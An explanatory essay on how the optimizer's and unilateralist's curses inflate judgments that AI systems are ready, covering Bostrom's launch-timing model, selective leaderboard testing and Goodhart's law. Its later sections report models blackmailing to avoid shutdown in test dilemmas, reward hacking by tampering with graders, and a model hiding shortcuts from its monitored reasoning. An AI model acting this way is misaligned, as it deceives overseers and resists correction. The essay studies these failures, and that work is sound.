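# The optimizer's curse and the unilateralist's curse in judgments that AI is ready

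## What a judgment that AI is ready compares

The optimizer's curse and the unilateralist's curse are two statistical effects that lead people to act on estimates that are too favourable. The optimizer's curse affects a single decision-maker who picks the best-looking of several options. The unilateralist's curse affects a group in which any one member can go ahead without the others. Neither depends on carelessness or bad motives. Both are relevant when AI developers judge whether a new system is ready, which they must do repeatedly. These judgments rest on tests and arguments that contain errors, and the errors that make a system look more ready than it is are the ones that lead to action.

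### What "ready" can mean

A system may be ready for release, meaning that the public can safely have it. It may be ready for use inside the company that built it, for instance to do research with little supervision. In the most demanding sense, a system is ready if people can safely give it powers that they would struggle to take back. A system can be ready in one sense but not another. For example, a model may be safe to offer as a chatbot behind content filters but not safe to give access to the code that trains its successor.

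Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, decides on release and internal use under its voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose current version took effect in July. Staff experts write a Risk Report, and then two people, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer, determine whether the assessment is adequate and whether the company's plans go forward. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body with a say in choosing directors, normally learn of the decision afterwards. Both must approve it when the case for proceeding relies heavily on "marginal" risk, that is, on the argument that Anthropic's systems look less risky given the risks that other developers' systems pose anyway. Outside reviewers comment publicly in some cases but have no veto. Other companies may divide the decision differently.

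The report must also explain whether the benefits justify the risks, so "ready" here is a comparison rather than a fixed safety level. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that the arrangement lets the company signal that it considers industry-wide risk unacceptably high and still proceed. A developer in that position would be claiming that releasing is better than holding back, given what its rivals are doing, which is a weaker claim than that the release is safe.

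Anthropic is more reserved about giving AI authority. In the constitution it wrote to shape Claude's character, it holds that humans cannot yet verify whether an AI's values and abilities meet the bar for trusting its judgment with a given set of powers. It therefore plans to extend autonomy step by step as trust grows, and accepts that some value may be lost if a model deserved more trust all along.

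### Estimates and their errors

A developer has finished a model and can release it today or hold it for six more months of safety work. The true value of releasing today, V, is how much better that is than waiting. If V is negative, the model is not ready.

Nobody observes V. The developer has a readiness estimate, one judge's figure for V, which equals V plus an error. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) models each decision-maker as seeing the true value plus his or her own random error. An estimate is unbiased if its errors would average out to zero over many repetitions, but a single unbiased estimate can still be badly wrong. The standard deviation measures the typical size of the error. When errors follow the usual bell curve, about two-thirds of them lie within one standard deviation of zero and about 95% within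 two.

Suppose the error has a standard deviation of 1 and the model in the example has a true value of −1. Its estimate will be positive whenever the error exceeds +1, which happens about 16% of the time. A developer that releases on any positive estimate has set its action threshold, the readiness estimate above which it goes ahead, at zero. If it raised the threshold to 1, it would release the unready model only about 2% of the time, but it would hold back a ready model with a true value of +1 half the time instead of 16% of the time. Moving the threshold makes one mistake less likely and the other more likely, so reducing both requires better estimates.

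The source of an error also matters, because it determines whether judges share the error. If the developer's safety team and an outside reviewer both rely on the same set of tests, and those tests miss a whole class of dangerous behaviour, both estimates will be too high by the same amount. This error is shared, while errors from each judge's own misreadings are private. Averaging many judges' estimates reduces the private error but leaves the shared error unchanged. The same distinction applies when one judge compares several versions of a model. An error that raises the estimate for every version equally will not change which one looks best, but it can push the best one over the threshold.

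Finally, the developer has a prior, which is its belief about V before any estimate comes in. If its earlier models, at the same stage of work, had true values that averaged −1 with a standard deviation of 1, that average and spread make up the prior. An estimate of +0.5 is then a weaker reason to think the model is ready than it would be if the earlier models had usually turned out ready.

### What waiting costs

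Because V is a difference, its zero point moves with the value of waiting. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher and one of the three authors just mentioned, has worked through an extreme case. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, begins with a choice between launching superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) at once and never launching it. Without it, he assumes, people have 40 years left to live on average. With it, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, roughly 0.07%, which works out to a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. The launch carries a probability x of killing everybody immediately. It raises life expectancy if

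(1 − x) · 1400 > 40,

and this holds for any x below about 97%. Measured in years of life per person, V is (1 − x) · 1400 − 40. A launch with a 90% chance of annihilation scores +100 on this scale, and one with a 98% chance scores −12. The result leans heavily on the size of the prize. If success added only 20 years to the average life, the highest tolerable risk would be one in three.

"Never" is a poor stand-in for "later", though, and Bostrom goes on to a model in which the developer can wait while safety work cuts the risk by a fixed fraction each year. Meanwhile people keep dying at the ordinary rate. Write m₀ for the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), m₁ for the rate after a successful launch (1/1400), and s for the continuous rate at which the risk declines. Life expectancy is then highest if the launch comes when the remaining risk has dropped to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + s). If the risk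 starts out below that level, the best time is now. His formula gives the following waits for two starting risks:

| Yearly cut in risk | Risk at which launching becomes best | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

For a system with a 15% risk of catastrophe, V is positive if safety work removes a tenth of the risk each year, so launching is the better choice in the model. V becomes negative if safety work halves the risk each year, because waiting six months or a year then reduces the risk substantially. Very slow progress favours an early launch because waiting achieves little, while very fast progress keeps the wait short.

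Bostrom expects progress on safety to be fastest just after a capable system first exists, when researchers can study the system itself. Many of his scenarios therefore favour a pause of months or a few years at that point, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The point at which launching becomes better than waiting also differs from person to person. Someone old or gravely ill has less time to wait for a safer launch and, on these assumptions, should want an earlier one than a healthy 20-year-old.

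### The dispute over Bostrom's model

These figures count only the interests of people now alive. Bostrom says so and leaves future generations to later work. Including them could change the answer completely. In a 2003 paper, he argued that once future people count, even very long delays can be best if they lower the risk of extinction. He also writes that the 2026 analysis does not by itself imply any policy, and in a preface to an online copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers.

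In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström finds these disclaimers inadequate and calls them the makings of a motte-and-bailey, in which someone advances a bold claim and retreats to a modest one under criticism. Bostrom can always reply that he only calculated where one moral perspective leads, but he chose to publish that calculation and postpone the other. Häggström also complains that the model counts people's welfare and mostly ignores their preferences. He suggests that hardly any ordinary person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000. Bostrom does discuss people's concern for their relatives and friends, and judges that the concern of the old for the young and of the young for the old roughly cancels out. His analysis doesn't cover concern for people not yet born. Häggström's third objection is that the paper doesn't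 discuss consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone takes such a step.

The complaint about preferences is hard to set aside, and one of Bostrom's footnotes strengthens it. He notes that the probability of doom could also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies at launch. On that reading, a launch certain to kill 96% of people satisfies the inequality as long as the remaining 4% get their 1,400 years, since 4% of 1,400 is 56, which exceeds 40. Few would call such a system ready. The arithmetic is correct, but average life expectancy captures little of what people have at stake, and the 97% figure is best taken as showing how far the zero point can move.

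### Errors under any threshold

Bostrom and Häggström disagree about how much risk is worth running, but both would still have to estimate how much risk a given system carries. Someone who accepts risks up to 97% can mistake a 98% risk for a 90% one, and someone who accepts risks only up to 1% can mistake a 3% risk for a 0.5% one. The two curses concern such errors, which arise wherever one sets the threshold, although an error is more likely to change the decision when the true risk is close to the threshold.

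Bostrom's paper contains a simple model of how weak the evidence from a safety test might be. A system whose risk of catastrophe is r fails the test with probability r and passes with probability 1 − r. A system with a 10% risk passes nine times in ten and one with a 20% risk passes eight times in ten, so a pass favours the safer system by odds of only 9 to 8. Five passes in a row would favour it by less than 2 to 1, if the risks stayed constant. The test is far better at exposing very dangerous systems, because one with a 95% risk passes only one time in twenty.

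The prior in this model gives equal probability to seven levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, with an average of 50%. A single pass lowers the average to about 20%, but leaves a chance of more than one in five that the true risk is 50% or higher. A developer that launches after the pass is relying on a result that a dangerous system will sometimes produce by luck. Waiting for further tests helps, and Bostrom's best policy launches sooner when tests go well and later when they go badly. But under any policy of that kind, the launch date depends on the estimate, so lucky errors can influence it.

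Errors have even more influence when a decision depends on the highest of several estimates. In the running example, the developer might estimate the readiness of five versions of its model and release the one that scores highest. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that an option chosen this way is on average worth less than its estimate, even when every estimate is unbiased. A related problem arises when five developers could each take the same step alone, such as releasing a system with some dangerous new ability. If each relies on its own estimate, the most optimistic one determines whether the step happens. Bostrom and colleagues showed that harmful steps then happen too often, again without bias in any single estimate. Here the five developers are all estimating the same true value, whereas the developer choosing among five versions makes every estimate itself,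 and the versions' true values may differ.

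## The optimizer's curse: why the best-looking option is overestimated

When a developer releases whichever of five versions has the highest readiness estimate, that version may rank first because it is good or because its estimate happened to be much too high, and often for both reasons. The chosen version's estimate is therefore too high on average.

Smith and Winkler described this problem for decision analysts, who estimate the value of each of a client's options and recommend the one with the highest estimate. They defined an option's true value as the figure that an analysis with unlimited time, money and computing power would produce. Real clients buy a cheaper analysis, perhaps a $50,000 study when working out the true value would cost millions. Smith and Winkler thought that repeated disappointment with the recommended options might be one reason decision-makers are sceptical of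 such studies.

The highest estimate tends to be too high even when every estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors average to zero. Suppose every model is truly worth 0. Some will still get an estimate of +1 by chance, and each of those estimates is too high by 1. Anyone who takes the highest estimate at face value is assuming that models with a given estimate have true values that average to it, which unbiasedness doesn't guarantee.

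### The proof

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces Smith and Winkler's examples and gives a short proof. Let A be the option with the highest estimate and B the option with the highest true value. They may be the same option. Write R for an option's estimate and V for its true value. Then

R(A) − V(A) ≥ R(A) − V(B) ≥ R(B) − V(B).

The first inequality holds because B has the highest true value, so subtracting V(B) instead of V(A) cannot give a larger result. The second holds because A has the highest estimate. If we repeat the exercise many times with fresh errors, B stays the same because it depends only on the true values. Its estimate is unbiased, so the right-hand side averages zero. The left-hand side is the error of the chosen option, so that error must average zero or more.

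The proof doesn't require errors to follow a bell curve, to be equally large for every option or to be independent. It also shows that the whole overestimate comes from cases where another option gets a higher estimate than the truly best one. When the best option wins, A and B are the same and the two ends of the chain are equal.

### How the effect grows with the number of options

Smith and Winkler's basic example has three options, each with a true value of 0. The estimates of those values are independent and normally distributed around 0, with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, and it is positive unless all three are negative, which happens one time in eight. The middle estimate averages 0 and the lowest −0.85, so the bias appears only when someone picks the option with the highest estimate, and a check of all three estimates over many repetitions would not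 find it.

The overestimate grows in proportion to the error in the estimates. If the estimates of three equally good projects have a standard deviation of $10 million, the chosen project will fall short of its estimate by $8.5 million on average.

More options make a large lucky error more likely. The chance that all n estimates fall below some level is the chance that any single one does, raised to the power n, and the average of the highest estimate follows from this. That average is 1.16 standard deviations with the developer's five versions, 1.54 with ten options, and 2.51 with 100. The growth slows, since going from one option to ten adds 1.54 while going from ten to 100 adds about 0.97. But it never stops, and a developer that can generate and score candidates with little effort may easily compare hundreds.

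### Differences between the true values

Options that are all equally good are the worst case, because even perfect estimates couldn't separate them. If one option is far better than the rest, it will nearly always have the highest estimate, and its estimate is unbiased. Smith and Winkler illustrated this with three options whose true values are evenly spaced, so that a gap of 1 means true values of −1, 0 and +1. The figures they printed in 2006 were wrong. A reader, Tim Nieman of Geomatrix Consultants, alerted them, and they traced the mistake to their simulation. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to*, the article, published new ones:

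| Gap between true values | Overestimate as first printed | Corrected overestimate | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

The effect shrinks as the gap between the options widens, but much more slowly than the first version suggested. When the gap is as large as the typical error, nearly two-thirds of the effect remains. Ben-Haim's notes still reproduce the old numbers.

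The numbers first printed closely match a different quantity, the amount by which the highest estimate exceeds the value of the truly best option. With a gap of 2, the highest estimate averages about 2.05 and the best option is worth 2, a difference of 0.05. But the chooser picks a worse option about 8% of the time, so the chosen option is worth only about 1.84 on average, and its estimate is too high by 0.21. In *Valuing Winners*, a study of business experiments, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) distinguish these two overestimates and call the difference between them regret, the value lost by not choosing the best option.

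In practice nobody knows the gaps, but a developer may have a rough idea of how much its options tend to differ. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, a study of AI systems that revise their own instructions, give a formula for this situation. Let the true values follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, and let each estimate have a private error with standard deviation e. The chosen option's estimate is then too high on average by

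κ · e² / √(s² + e²),

where κ is the average highest value from the equal-options case, such as 1.54 for ten options. If s is zero, the overestimate is simply κ times e. If the true values vary as much as the errors, with s and e both equal to 1, it falls from 1.54 to 1.09. Better tests reduce it quickly: halving the error to 0.5 while s stays at 1 brings it down to 0.34.

### From oil auctions to a single decision-maker

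Oil companies ran into a version of this problem decades earlier. According to AAPG Explorer's *Bid Winners Can Face 'Curse'*, Atlantic Richfield once bought everything it bid on at a sale, which strained its budget for a couple of years. Three employees, Ed Capen, Robert Clapp and William Campbell, had the job of preventing a repeat. In 1971 they published an explanation of what economists now call the winner's curse. When several companies bid for the drilling rights to one tract, each relying on its own experts, the highest bidder tends to be one whose experts were too optimistic. A company's estimates can therefore be right on average over all the tracts it bids on, yet too high on average over the tracts it wins. *On Competitive Bidding* (1975) supported this claim with a formal model and showed that it holds much more generally.

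The auction involves many judges and one item, whereas Smith and Winkler's client has one set of analysts and many items. In both cases, an estimate leads to action only if it is higher than the others. In *The Winner's Curse*, Thaler (1988) describes two versions of the curse. The auction winner may lose money by paying more than the item is worth, or may merely find that the item is worth less than its experts estimated. The optimizer's curse resembles the second, milder version, because the chosen option can be worth less than estimated and still be worth having.

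Thaler describes an experiment in which Max Bazerman and William Samuelson had MBA students bid for jars of coins and other small objects, each jar worth $8. The students' guesses averaged $5.13, but the winning bids averaged $10.01. Winners overpaid on average, even though the average guess was too low, because only the highest bid counted.

The evidence from real auctions is more mixed. Thaler cites an analysis of 1,223 leases in the Gulf of Mexico, sold between 1954 and 1969, which found an average loss of about $192,000 per lease. Another team studied the same sales using a lower discount rate and other different assumptions. They concluded that the companies made money, but calculated that 12 of the 18 main bidders would have earned more by lowering all their bids. Whether the companies lost money depends on accounting choices, but the evidence that many of them bid too high is stronger.

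Economists studying corporate investment later found that the effect occurs even without rival bidders. Rasmusen (1992), in *Managerial Conservatism and Rational Information Acquisition*, credits this observation to work by Keith Brown and Seymour Smidt in the 1970s. Firms adopt projects with high estimates and reject those with low ones, so the estimates of adopted projects will look too optimistic in hindsight. Rasmusen also cites a survey of financial officers at large American companies, 80% of whom thought proposals for new investments overstated revenue. Some blamed deliberate exaggeration and a similar number blamed inexperience, but selection could produce part of the pattern without either.

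In 1984 J. Richard Harrison and James March used the term "postdecision surprise" for the gap between what a decision-maker expects and what then happens. Smith and Winkler adopted the phrase and, in 2006, named the general effect the optimizer's curse. Gelman (2026), in a blog post titled *The optimizer's curse*, recalls that he and two colleagues reached a similar result independently. Their 2007 paper dealt with plans that involve many separate choices. If a planner values each choice at the estimate of its better-looking option, the planner overestimates the value of the whole plan.

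### Picking the best and deciding to act

If every estimate has the same typical error, the option with the highest estimate is still the best guess, even though that estimate is inflated. A commenter argues that the curse therefore doesn't matter to someone who only wants the best option, under Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011), a post on the forum LessWrong. This is largely correct. Berman and colleagues note that regret depends only on which option one picks, not on its estimated value. In their simulations of experiments in which one option was truly better, picking the highest uncorrected estimate was the best way to keep regret low. Gelman likewise describes the curse as over-optimism about what a decision will yield, and doesn't take it to mean that the decision is bad.

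The reply depends on the errors being about equally large. Another commenter under Muehlhauser's post imagines ten boxes of gold coins, each with a label that estimates its contents. One label reads 50 and is very reliable. The other nine are unreliable, and the highest of them reads 60. Each of these nine boxes actually holds 45 coins, so someone who picks the box with the highest label gives up about five coins. An AI developer could make the same mistake by choosing a new safety method with two promising test results over an older one with a slightly lower score and a long record. In such cases the ranking itself has to change, which requires adjusting each estimate for its reliability. This is the idea behind shrinkage.

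Even with equal errors, the reply assumes that the chooser has to take one of the options, but a developer can also wait. Berman and colleagues use the term "champion-challenger" for this kind of comparison, in which new options have to beat what is already in place by enough to justify the switch. Besides identifying the best option, the developer then needs to know whether that option's true value is above zero, and the curse inflates the estimate it would use to judge this.

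Suppose a developer tries ten safety approaches on the same model. Under each of them, releasing the model now is truly worse than waiting, with V equal to −1, and each estimate of V has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the ten estimates averages −1 + 1.54, or about +0.54. Each approach has a 16% chance of making release look better than waiting. The chance that none of them does is only about 18% (0.84 to the tenth power), so a developer with an action threshold of zero will release an unready model about 82% of the time. This happens even though the developer makes no ranking error, since the approaches are equally bad.

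When the developer goes ahead, the winning estimate averages about +0.71, which is 1.71 above the truth. Even with four approaches instead of ten, there is an even chance that at least one looks ready. A developer that tests only one approach, and releases only if the estimate is positive, will also be too optimistic about the models it releases. Hu and Tang calculate this for a single candidate with a true value of −1 and an error with a standard deviation of 1. The error averages zero over all tests, but about 1.53 over the tests the candidate passes. They also show that a system that keeps any change that scores better than the current version can get steadily worse, even though every change it keeps registers as an improvement. In their model, this happens when all the proposed changes are equally harmful and each round uses a fresh test.

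If the approaches really differ, trying more of them also makes it more likely that one is good, so a wider search can still be worthwhile. The figures below come from Hu and Tang's model and describe the approach with the highest estimate, whether or not the developer goes ahead with it. They assume ten approaches whose true values average −1 and whose estimates have a private error of 1.

| Standard deviation of the true values | Average highest estimate | Average true value of that approach |
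|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.54 | −1.00 |
| 0.5 | +0.72 | −0.66 |
| 1 | +1.18 | +0.09 |
| 2 | +2.44 | +1.75 |

In the first two rows, the best-looking approach appears better than waiting but is worse on average. In the third, it appears clearly better but is about as good as waiting. The search reliably finds something worth releasing only in the last row. The highest estimates in the first two rows differ by less than 0.2, so a developer whose highest estimate is about +0.6 can't tell from that estimate alone which row it is in.

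Rasmusen argues that a firm should require a new project to look more than slightly better than the status quo, but his argument assumes that the firm knows what the status quo is worth. If that value were just as uncertain, the reason for a higher bar would disappear. AI developers don't know the value of waiting either, but this gives them only limited reassurance when there are many candidates. Suppose the estimate for waiting has an independent error of 1, and the developer picks the highest of the eleven estimates. Although waiting is truly better than every approach by 1, it loses about two times in three, because the ten approaches have ten chances of a lucky error to waiting's one.

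### When the options share an error

These calculations assume that the errors are independent, but errors in the estimates for versions of one model rarely will be. Smith and Winkler give an example with two equally good options. The estimate for each option is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the chosen option's estimate is too high on average by half the fixed amount. If the errors always coincide, both estimates are too high half the time and too low the other half, so the average overestimate is zero.

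If the errors in the estimates for the ten safety approaches were entirely shared, the chance of an unjustified release would fall from 82% to 16%. But when the mistake occurred, all ten approaches would look ready at once. A developer might take their agreement as strong confirmation, although it would contain no more information than a single test. If half the variance of the error were shared and half private, the highest estimate would average about +0.09, even though every approach is worth −1.

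This reduction also depends on the shared error averaging zero, but tests that miss a whole class of dangerous behaviour tend to make every approach look too safe. If they raise all ten estimates by 0.5, and the private errors still have a standard deviation of 1, the best estimate averages +1.04 and the chance that at least one approach looks ready rises from 82% to about 97%.

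## How selection enters the testing of AI systems

Before a release, a developer selects which training run to continue, which saved copy of the model to develop further, which safety method to keep and which version to ship. Each time, it relies on scores that contain errors. It can also select among tests. If a company measures the same danger in five ways and relies on the most reassuring result, it has picked the highest of five estimates of safety, even if it has only one model.

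Outsiders rarely see the scores of the versions a company rejected, so they usually can't tell how much selection went into a published score. A 2025 audit of a public leaderboard gave them a partial view.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023, is a website where anyone can enter a prompt, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score for each model, using a statistical method also used to rank players in games. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed data on two million of these contests and audited 243 models from 42 providers. They found that the site let some companies enter many unreleased versions anonymously and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions this way in March 2025, just before it released Llama 4, and 16 more on the site's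 leaderboard for models that handle images. Google tested ten between January and March. The audit found no private versions from academic labs.

These counts show how much opportunity the companies had to select, but not how much selection raised their scores, because the auditors couldn't see the private results. The auditors therefore entered two identical copies of a model called Aya-Vision-8B without telling the site's organisers that the copies were the same. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. A company that published only the higher score would have gained several places by luck.

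This experiment is this section's most direct evidence of the optimizer's curse, because identical copies have the same true value, so any difference between their scores must be error. But it compared only one pair, and the gap is unremarkable. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points either way. If that is the usual 95% interval, the error has a standard deviation of about 11 points, and two identical copies would differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time. With errors of that size, the best of 27 identical versions would score about 22 points too high on average.

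The auditors also entered two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B. Both had been strong final candidates by internal measures. They scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine other models between them. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that wide, so voters probably preferred one version. A developer that picked the higher-scoring version would get a model that voters like better and, most likely, a score somewhat too high. One round of voting isn't enough to tell how much of the gap comes from voters' preference and how much from chance.

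The same problem affects the paper's simulations. The simulated versions differ in true skill, so the best score rises with the number of versions partly because a wider search finds better models. The paper also reports the size of the gain inconsistently, with a summary giving about 100 points from ten versions and the main text about 50 points from 20. The experiment with identical copies is better evidence, though it is small. Several of the auditors work at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise and has its own models on the leaderboard, as they acknowledge.

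Votes on Chatbot Arena measure what people like, not safety. But the situation Singh and colleagues describe could arise just as easily in safety work. Developers typically finish with several candidates of similar overall quality, each better at different tasks, and a clear lead on one leaderboard can determine which becomes the official model.

### Choosing by safety score

Many safety tests count how often a model misbehaves in a limited number of runs, so chance can strongly affect the measured rate. If a developer tests ten versions that each misbehave in 8% of runs, using 125 independent runs per version, the lowest measured rate will be about 4.5% on average. The developer would seem to have nearly halved the misbehavior rate by choosing that version, even though all ten are equally flawed. With 12,500 runs per version, the lowest measured rate would average about 7.6%.

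*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes choices of this kind made by researchers at Anthropic. The company had found that AI models sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. To reduce this behaviour, the researchers trained models on many datasets and compared how often each model misbehaved in three dilemmas, which gave it the chance to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They call this iteration one of the most important parts of the work.

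They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on dilemmas similar to those in the test, using only examples in which the AI behaved well. They then tried to improve the examples by giving the model that wrote them extra instructions, such as to be honest or to defer to human judgment, and removing those instructions before training. They list eight sets of instructions and report the result for the best one. A different approach used conversations in which the AI advises a person facing an ethical dilemma.

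| Training data | Amount (tokens, or word fragments) | Misbehaviour in the three dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| No additional data | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas similar to the test | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, best extra instructions | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same approach, larger dataset | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Since the researchers chose among datasets by their test scores, the best rates are probably slightly too good. The effect is unlikely to be large. In one comparison, a change to about 2% was within the margin of error, whereas the better datasets lowered the rate by around 20 percentage points. Some comparisons also gave similar results when the researchers repeated them with datasets of equal size. But Kutasov and colleagues don't report how much the winning dataset's score changed on a new sample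 of similar dilemmas, so their study doesn't measure the optimizer's curse. Its main finding concerns a different way a good score can mislead.

### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it to control something. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen. The examples in the last column apply these categories to AI testing.

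| Kind | How the measure fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for a high score also selects for errors in the score | Publishing the better of two scores for identical models |
| Extremal | Selection leads into a range where the score no longer tracks the goal as it used to | Relying on a test designed for weak models to judge a much stronger one |
| Causal | The person who uses the measure does something that breaks its link to the goal | Training a model on cases like those in the test |
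| Adversarial | Someone with different goals breaks the link | An AI system that cheats on the test |

The optimizer's curse is an example of regressional failure. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, illustrates this with a basketball team that picks players by height alone. Height is imperfectly related to skill, so the tallest candidates will usually be less exceptional in skill than in height. *Embedded Agency* calls regressional failure the easiest kind to beat, because Bayes' rule (the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence) gives the right discount for a high score. Extremal failure is harder to anticipate, since a system's behaviour may change sharply with little warning.

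One event can fit more than one category. When a company tests 27 versions and publishes the best score, the statistical mechanism is regressional. For the leaderboard's organisers, who want an accurate ranking, the company is also an adversary.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, an online response to the classification, objects that the regressional kind doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. This is a fair point, because when two identical copies get different scores, the votes are still as informative about the models as before, and a reader who saw both scores would not be misled. The problem comes only from reporting the maximum. In the other three cases, the test itself becomes a worse guide to the goal.

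Even regressional selection can go badly wrong if a few errors are very large. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the outcome depends on how often the measure and the goal differ greatly. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which optimizing the measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal.

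A simple example shows why large errors matter. Ordinary errors in a readiness estimate have a standard deviation of 1, but one version in a hundred triggers a bug in the scoring program that adds 20 to its estimate. A developer that tries ten versions has only about a one in ten chance of encountering the bug. If it tries 1,000, about ten will trigger the bug, and one of those will almost certainly have the highest estimate. The other 990 have practically no chance of being chosen, so the chosen model is about as good as the one with the highest estimate in a search of only ten versions, but its estimate is too high by more than 20.

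### Training that changes what a test measures

Training on material that resembles a test can raise the score without any luck. In a controlled experiment, Singh and colleagues trained models on mixtures with different shares of data from Chatbot Arena, then measured how often each model won comparisons on ArenaHard, a set of prompts chosen to resemble those on the site. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%, but brought limited benefits on other tasks. A company that privately tests more versions therefore gains more than a better chance of publishing a high score, because it also collects more of the site's prompts, which it can use for training.

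The models in this experiment did get better at answering Arena prompts, and a repeat of the test would probably confirm it. But it would be a mistake to treat the higher score as an equal improvement in general ability. Performance on these prompts was a sample of what the models could do before the training, but afterwards it partly reflected practice on that kind of prompt.

Kutasov and colleagues found the same problem in safety training. Models they trained on dilemmas similar to the test did much better on the test, but did not improve correspondingly in separate automated audits, which look for misbehaviour in a wider range of situations. The advice data reduced misbehaviour on the test just as much with a small fraction of the material, and the resulting model had the best overall result for misaligned behaviour in the audit. A developer that looked only at the three test dilemmas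 would have had no reason to prefer either model, since both misbehaved about 1% of the time.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released, shows a similar pattern. Anthropic trained it on artificial dilemmas, and its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. In situations very different from its training, however, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had not trained on those dilemmas. The two models also differ in other ways, so the controlled experiments on Claude Sonnet 4 are stronger evidence. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that training on test-like cases is risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much overall.

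A mathematical example from philosophy makes clear that this kind of failure doesn't require any measurement error. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, studies a model in which someone cares about two things but improves only one of them. Call the amounts x and y, with a true value of x + y. Limited resources mean that neither amount can fall below zero and that

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20.

In AI testing, x could be good behaviour in the situations a test covers and y good behaviour everywhere else. If both start at 3, the true value, which is their sum, is 6. At first the developer can raise x without lowering y, and the total reaches 6.58 when x is about 3.58. After that, every gain in x requires a larger loss in y. If the developer keeps going until x is as high as possible, x ends at about 4.25 and y at zero, so the true value falls to about 4.25 even though the score for x was accurate throughout.

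The result depends on where the developer starts. From x = 2 and y = 2, the same procedure still raises the true value from 4 to 4.25, though 6.64 was possible. Neth also points out that his general results concern the long run and don't show how soon the harm begins. AI training need not involve such a strict trade-off. In Anthropic's experiments, the test-like dilemmas mostly failed to improve behaviour elsewhere, rather than making it worse.

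### Systems that game the test

An AI system can also get a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task properly, for example by tampering with the program that grades its work. Researchers call this reward hacking. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the security company Gray Swan tested leading models for this behaviour in 25 scenarios, repeating each variant five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Chance could explain small differences between models ranked next to each other, but not a gap of this size.

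These figures measure cheating that the test could detect. How often a model cheats may depend on the circumstances of the test. *why do models task game*, a 2026 Alignment Forum study, examined several models that met the formal requirements of a task while missing its purpose. For one of them, DeepSeek v4 Pro, the researchers found that this behaviour depended partly on what the model believed about oversight and the grader's ability. If a model behaves better when it expects someone to check its work, a low rate of cheating under close supervision is weak evidence about how it will behave without it.

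Developers can look for shortcuts in a model's written reasoning, which it produces before answering. Plans to cheat often appear there. But the reasoning is another measure, and training can make it unreliable. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to a model's reasoning. Terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the course of training, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes at length. Anyone who used those terms to track the problem would have seen a large apparent improvement.

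The solutions themselves gave the opposite impression. Features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the 26% increase reflects the number of shortcuts, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the scoring process had no access to the reasoning, the model mentioned its shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. This comparison suggests that the penalty caused the change, although it comes from a small training run that was not part of any released model.

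The penalty favoured reasoning that didn't mention shortcuts. Training could satisfy it by changing what the model wrote without changing what it did, even if the model never intended to hide anything. The model was gaming its tasks, and Google's own training made this harder to see. Dragan and Popa cite this case as an example of why Google does not penalise what models write in their reasoning.

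### What more testing can fix

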